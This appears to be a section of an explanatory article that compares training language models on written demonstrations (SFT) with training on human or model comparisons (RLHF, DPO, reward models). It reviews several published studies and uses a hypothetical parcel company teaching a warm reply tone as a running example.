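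The demonstrations and the comparisons had different targets. The demonstrations were summaries that people had written of their own posts, and nobody had instructed them to summarize faithfully. One poster asked for advice about a first date and wrote that he was nervous, excited and a bit scared. His summary says he is "terrified", which is livelier but less accurate. For the comparisons, the researchers trained annotators to judge how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who couldn't read it. They also answered the annotators' questions in a chat room and monitored their work. The annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

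The costs were also very different. The posters' summaries already existed, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations. If writing a careful summary takes three times as long as comparing two, labelers could have written about 21,600 summaries in the same hours. SFT on those might have closed much of the gap.

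The final judges came from the same trained workforce that made the comparisons. This suited the researchers, who wanted to apply their own standard, but the results don't show what other readers would prefer.

The researchers had people improve summaries with small edits, some of which made them shorter. Other people preferred the improved, shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A company that used this reward model to teach concision, a graded quality, would be working against the model's bias towards length.

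### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 had better demonstrations, because paid annotators wrote them following the company's instructions. For the reward model, annotators ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons, so the full set contained at least about 200,000.

In the InstructGPT experiment, people preferred the SFT models to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and the RLHF models to the SFT models. Annotators who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so this experiment meets the condition about judges, unlike the summary experiment.

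The project's most quoted result is that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result is of little help in choosing between demonstrations and comparisons, because the smaller model had learned from both and GPT-3 from neither.

The RLHF models also required more human work than the SFT models, since they started from SFT and then used the rankings. To find out whether the rankings were a better use of money, OpenAI would have had to spend the same amount on more demonstrations and train another model on those.

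### Keeping the text and removing the contrast

A developer who already has comparisons can run a cheaper test by using only the preferred reply from each pair for SFT. The resulting model trains on the same preferred text as a DPO model and requires the same annotation time, but it does not train on the rejected replies.

The parcel example shows what to expect. Suppose the model that copies the annotators' mixture of tones writes two replies to each message, and annotators choose between them according to the managers' scores of 0, 1, 2 and 1. The table compares ideal SFT on the winners with the earlier results for ideal DPO.

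| Training | Curt | Pleasant | Warm | Effusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| SFT on preferred replies | 5% | 34% | 52% | 9% |
| The same, repeated with new pairs | 2% | 27% | 65% | 7% |
| DPO with β = 1 | 2% | 25% | 67% | 6% |
| DPO with β = 0.25 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0% |

SFT on the winners helps only a little, because many pairs contain two pleasant replies, so many of the winners are still pleasant. DPO instead learns from the odds that one reply beats another, and a low β amplifies those odds.

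Two rounds of SFT move the model about as far from its starting point as DPO with β = 1 does. When DPO beats this SFT baseline, it may just be because DPO moved the model further in the right direction. A careful test would also compare the two methods at the same distance from the starting model.

Rafailov and colleagues included SFT on preferred replies in their tests of DPO. One test used about 170,000 conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only practical method whose replies beat the preferred replies in the test data. SFT on preferred replies was unlikely to beat them, because a model that copied them perfectly would only tie. DPO also started from the model already trained with this SFT, so it received more training.

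For summaries, DPO and fine-tuning on the preferred summaries started from the same SFT model and used the same comparisons. This makes the experiment close to a fair test of whether it helps to contrast preferred summaries with rejected ones. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and did better than those of the model fine-tuned on preferred summaries.

It is a much less fair test of demonstrations, because a preferred reply may be only the better of two mediocre ones. A company that hires someone to write warm replies can reasonably expect better ones.

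### Book descriptions for particular readers

In *GRAVITY*, Dey, Rosa and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and DPO on a more subjective task, rewriting book descriptions to appeal to particular readers. They profiled 400 Amazon reviewers from the United States, Brazil, India and Japan by age group, gender, country, favourite genres, personality and values. GPT-4o inferred the values from each person's reviews, and another model inferred the personality.

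The researchers then made about 1,000 preference pairs for each reader, without asking the readers to compare anything. Some pairs set a favourite genre against a very different one, or set descriptions of books from the two genres against each other. Others contained two ways of reacting to a situation, and the reader's profile determined which one was labelled as preferred. For example, a reader who seemed to value leisure was assumed to prefer a story about a woman who meets her friends after work to one about a man who thinks leisure wastes time.

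The researchers used these pairs directly for DPO. For SFT, they gave the model a reader's demographic details and a scenario, and trained it to predict which option the reader would choose. The SFT model therefore had no examples of personalized book descriptions to imitate.

After training, the models rewrote book descriptions, and GPT-4o judged the rewrites while role-playing each reader. These are the results for four of the nine methods.

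| Method | Ranked first | Preferred to the original | Interest, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the reader's past reviews | 4.75% | 75.5% | 4.16 |
| SFT on the chosen options | 20.25% | 72.58% | 3.98 |
| DPO on the preference pairs | 24.5% | 82.67% | 4.10 |
| DPO on engaging and dull descriptions | 20.75% | 79.0% | 4.24 |

DPO's lead over SFT in first places may be due to chance. All nine methods' shares are multiples of 0.25%, as they would be if there were one verdict for each of the 400 readers. If so, DPO came first 98 times and SFT 81 times. The 10-point difference in how often the judge preferred the new description to the original is less likely to be due to chance. But the judge also preferred a plain rewrite, with no personal information, 63.5% of the time, so this measure partly reflects livelier writing in general.

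Dey and colleagues say they trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with both methods, although their appendix names a 3-billion-parameter one for DPO. Both methods used the same preference data, so the data cost about the same for each. GPT-4o, the final judge, was not independent, because it had also helped build the profiles and write the scenarios.

The researchers could have run a better test with data they already had. For the last method in the table, GPT-4o wrote an engaging and a dull description of each book, and the researchers used both for DPO. SFT on the engaging descriptions alone would have shown how well the model could learn the style from examples. The study's other SFT method doesn't show this either, because it trained the model to write readers' reviews.

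The researchers also asked 120 people to rank the original descriptions against versions from a prompted model and the DPO model. The DPO model's version came first 61% of the time. The ranking didn't include a version from an SFT model, so it doesn't help to compare DPO with SFT.

### When more demonstrations stop helping

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to improve how models write long texts, including reports, legal documents and stories. SFT seemed to reach its limit, since doubling the demonstrations for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 12,000 to 24,000 barely changed its average score on three writing tests. Reinforcement learning raised that score.

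| Training | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.17 | 84.04 |
| SFT with twice as many demonstrations | 82.00 | — |
| SFT, then more SFT on stronger models' texts | 82.00 | 84.07 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 84.49 | 87.29 |

The reward came from comparisons made by a stronger model, Qwen-Plus, rather than by people. For each request, the model in training wrote a text, and Qwen-Plus compared it with a reference text. The reward was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The reference texts came from four stronger models and from the original version of the model in training. Training started with the weakest reference text for each request and moved to a better one whenever the model won.

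About 400 updates with 32 texts each came to roughly 12,800 judgements, similar to the 12,000 added demonstrations. The judgements cost $53.50, or less than half a cent each, but each run also needed 24 hours on eight GPUs, and preparing the reference texts had cost about $609.

The extra SFT on stronger models' texts serves as a control, showing that the improvement from reinforcement learning didn't come simply from seeing better writing on the same requests. But these texts came from several models and covered only about 3,000 requests, so they may have been too few or too varied to teach a consistent style.

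In another test, the researchers replaced the references with texts the model itself had written before reinforcement learning. Its score on one of the writing tests still rose from 83.71 to 86.80, close to the 86.98 it reached with references from Qwen-Plus. The model could therefore improve without better texts to copy, as long as a good judge identified which of its own texts were better. When every reference was the best available, the score fell to 82.51. Lei and colleagues explain that the model's texts then beat the references too rarely for it to learn much.

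Asking the judge for a score instead of a comparison produced only 84.50. This probably understates how well scoring works, because the judge making comparisons was also given a reference text.

Judges other than Qwen-Plus scored the final texts, so the models couldn't succeed just by fitting Qwen-Plus's scoring. But one of those judges had helped select the training requests, and the reward used some of that test's criteria. People who compared texts written for 100 requests also preferred those from the reinforcement-learning models. The target was overall quality rather than tone, and a model that no longer improves with more examples of good reports might still improve a lot from its first 500 examples of a warm reply.

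### Why a reward model should add nothing

These results are puzzling in one respect. A reward model learns about people's preferences only from their comparisons, so training a language model against it adds no new human judgement. Training the language model directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, ought to work just as well.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove this for an ideal case. Suppose every possible reward model corresponds to a language model π, and scores a reply by the logarithm of the probability that π gives it:

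r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

Now suppose that one such reward model fits the comparisons best, and the developer trains a new language model, π′, to get high scores while keeping its replies varied. Training maximizes the average score plus the entropy of π′, written H:

E_π′[log π(y | x)] + H(π′) = −KL(π′ ‖ π)

The right-hand side is highest when π′ equals π, so reinforcement learning only returns the language model that was already implicit in the reward model. The developer could have found that model directly by fitting it to the comparisons. The same holds when training keeps the model close to a reference model, and the direct method is then DPO.

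The proof assumes that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same preferences, and that training finds the best solution in both cases. The version with a reference model also assumes that the network can represent that solution.

This theorem compares two ways of using comparisons. "Maximum likelihood" here means fitting people's choices between replies, not imitating demonstrations, so the theorem doesn't imply that demonstrations contain as much information as comparisons do.

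Swamy and colleagues also show that a simplified version of SPIN, which treats each demonstration as better than the model's own reply, on average changes the model in the same way as SFT. The model's replies contribute nothing to the average change because their probabilities always add up to 1.

### Why it may help anyway

In practice, using comparisons to train a reward model can work better than training the language model on them directly. Swamy and colleagues tested both methods on the Reddit summaries, using DPO each time so that the training algorithm couldn't explain a difference. One model learned directly from people's comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second model did better. A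 round of this training also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO, without new human data.

The researchers then tested several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More training | Same number of updates for both | The gap remained |
| A stronger tie to the reference model | Same penalty for both | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make good solutions easier to find | Nearly three times as many training pairs | Almost no further gain |
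| Reward models make better use of varied comparisons | Comparisons of summaries from one model only | A round after ordinary DPO still helped |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar replies better | Ordinary reward models against scores implied by language models | Ordinary ones were better, but on familiar replies too |

The last result still needs explaining, because both kinds of scorer started from the same model and learned from the same data. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging is simpler to learn than writing. Similarly, it is easier to check that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to know which way to turn at every junction.

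Their argument depends on two assumptions. The rule that describes good replies must be simpler than the rule for writing them, and neural networks must need less data to learn simple rules than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to learn either. A reward model would then learn a fairly simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning would search only among language models that follow this rule, rather than among all those that fit the data.

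The researchers used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked summaries about as good as those a much larger one picked, as one would expect if judging summaries is simple. This is in slight tension with the results of Stiennon and colleagues, whose reward models became about 1.8 points more accurate each time their size doubled. Both findings could be true, since a small improvement in accuracy may not change which summary is picked.

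This explanation is tentative, and the researchers claim only to have found less evidence against it than against the other explanations. It also doesn't clearly favour reinforcement learning for warmth. A judge of warmth may need to notice only a few things, such as an apology and the number of exclamation marks, but writing warmly may be just as simple to learn, because a modern model can already do it and training mostly has to make it do so more often. The gap between judging and writing is probably wider for humour or vivid description.

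### Three differences that most studies combine

In most of these experiments, the better model differed from the worse one in the kind and amount of data it was trained on and in whether it trained on its own replies. The summarization and InstructGPT studies changed all three at once.

Comparing DPO with SFT on the preferred replies comes closest to isolating the effect of the kind of data, because both methods draw on the same comparisons and neither needs the model to write anything new. The results suggest that including the rejected replies in training helps. Lei and colleagues tested the effect of more data by doubling the demonstrations and found no improvement. But their reinforcement learning introduced both comparisons and the model's own texts, and they didn't separate the two by training a model with DPO on fixed pairs of reference texts.

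Swamy and colleagues kept the human data fixed, changed only whether the model trained on its own replies, and found that doing so helped. DITTO also trains the model on its own replies, unlike SFT, so some of the benefit that people attribute to comparisons may come from correcting what the model currently writes. In one of Swamy and colleagues' tests, all the comparisons were between summaries from the SFT model itself, and ordinary DPO did about as well as the first round of training with a reward model. A company that collects comparisons of its own model's replies may therefore get much of the benefit without building a reward model.

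Practitioners' advice doesn't settle whether demonstrations or comparisons teach tone better. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes that imitation is faster, cheaper and more stable when a model only needs to adopt a tone. In the next chapter, he lists tone among the reasons to use preference tuning. His experiments are mainly on mathematics, search and programming, so neither recommendation is based on a test of tone.

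The parcel company could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It would give two groups of employees the same sample of a level 3 reply and the same number of hours. One group would write replies, and the other would compare replies from the company's model. The company would train one copy of the model with SFT on the written replies, another with DPO on the comparisons, and a third with SFT on the preferred replies. Customers who had not taken part would then rate replies one at a time as too cool, about right or too warm.

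The table below lists the studies closest to such a test. It leaves out the fiction study, which trained no model on comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues' work on style, which had no demonstrations of the target styles.

| Study | Quality taught | Who wrote the demonstrations | Who judged the training pairs | Amounts | Winner | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Quality of summaries | Reddit users | Trained annotators | About 117,000 summaries; 64,832 comparisons | SFT, then RLHF | Writers and judges had different targets |
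| InstructGPT | Following instructions well | Paid annotators | Paid annotators | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts; rankings for about 33,000 | SFT, then RLHF | Rankings were added to the demonstrations |
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue test | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Language models, with people choosing the better reply | Paid annotators | The same comparisons of about 170,000 conversations | DPO | DPO came after SFT, so it had more training |
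| Shaikh and colleagues | One person's email style | One researcher | The same researcher | 4 emails; up to 500 comparisons | Demonstrations, using DITTO | The model rarely wrote in the right style |
| Dey and colleagues | Appeal to a particular reader | No one wrote personalized descriptions | No one; labels came from inferred profiles | About 400,000 pairs for both | DPO | SFT taught the model to predict choices |
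| Lei and colleagues | Quality of long texts | Mostly language models | Qwen-Plus | 12,000 or 24,000 demonstrations; about 12,800 verdicts | SFT, then reinforcement learning | The winner also trained on its own texts |
| Swamy and colleagues | Quality of summaries | Reddit users, for the starting model only | Annotators; GPT-4o in one test | The same comparisons for both | DPO on the model's own summaries | No contest between demonstrations and comparisons |
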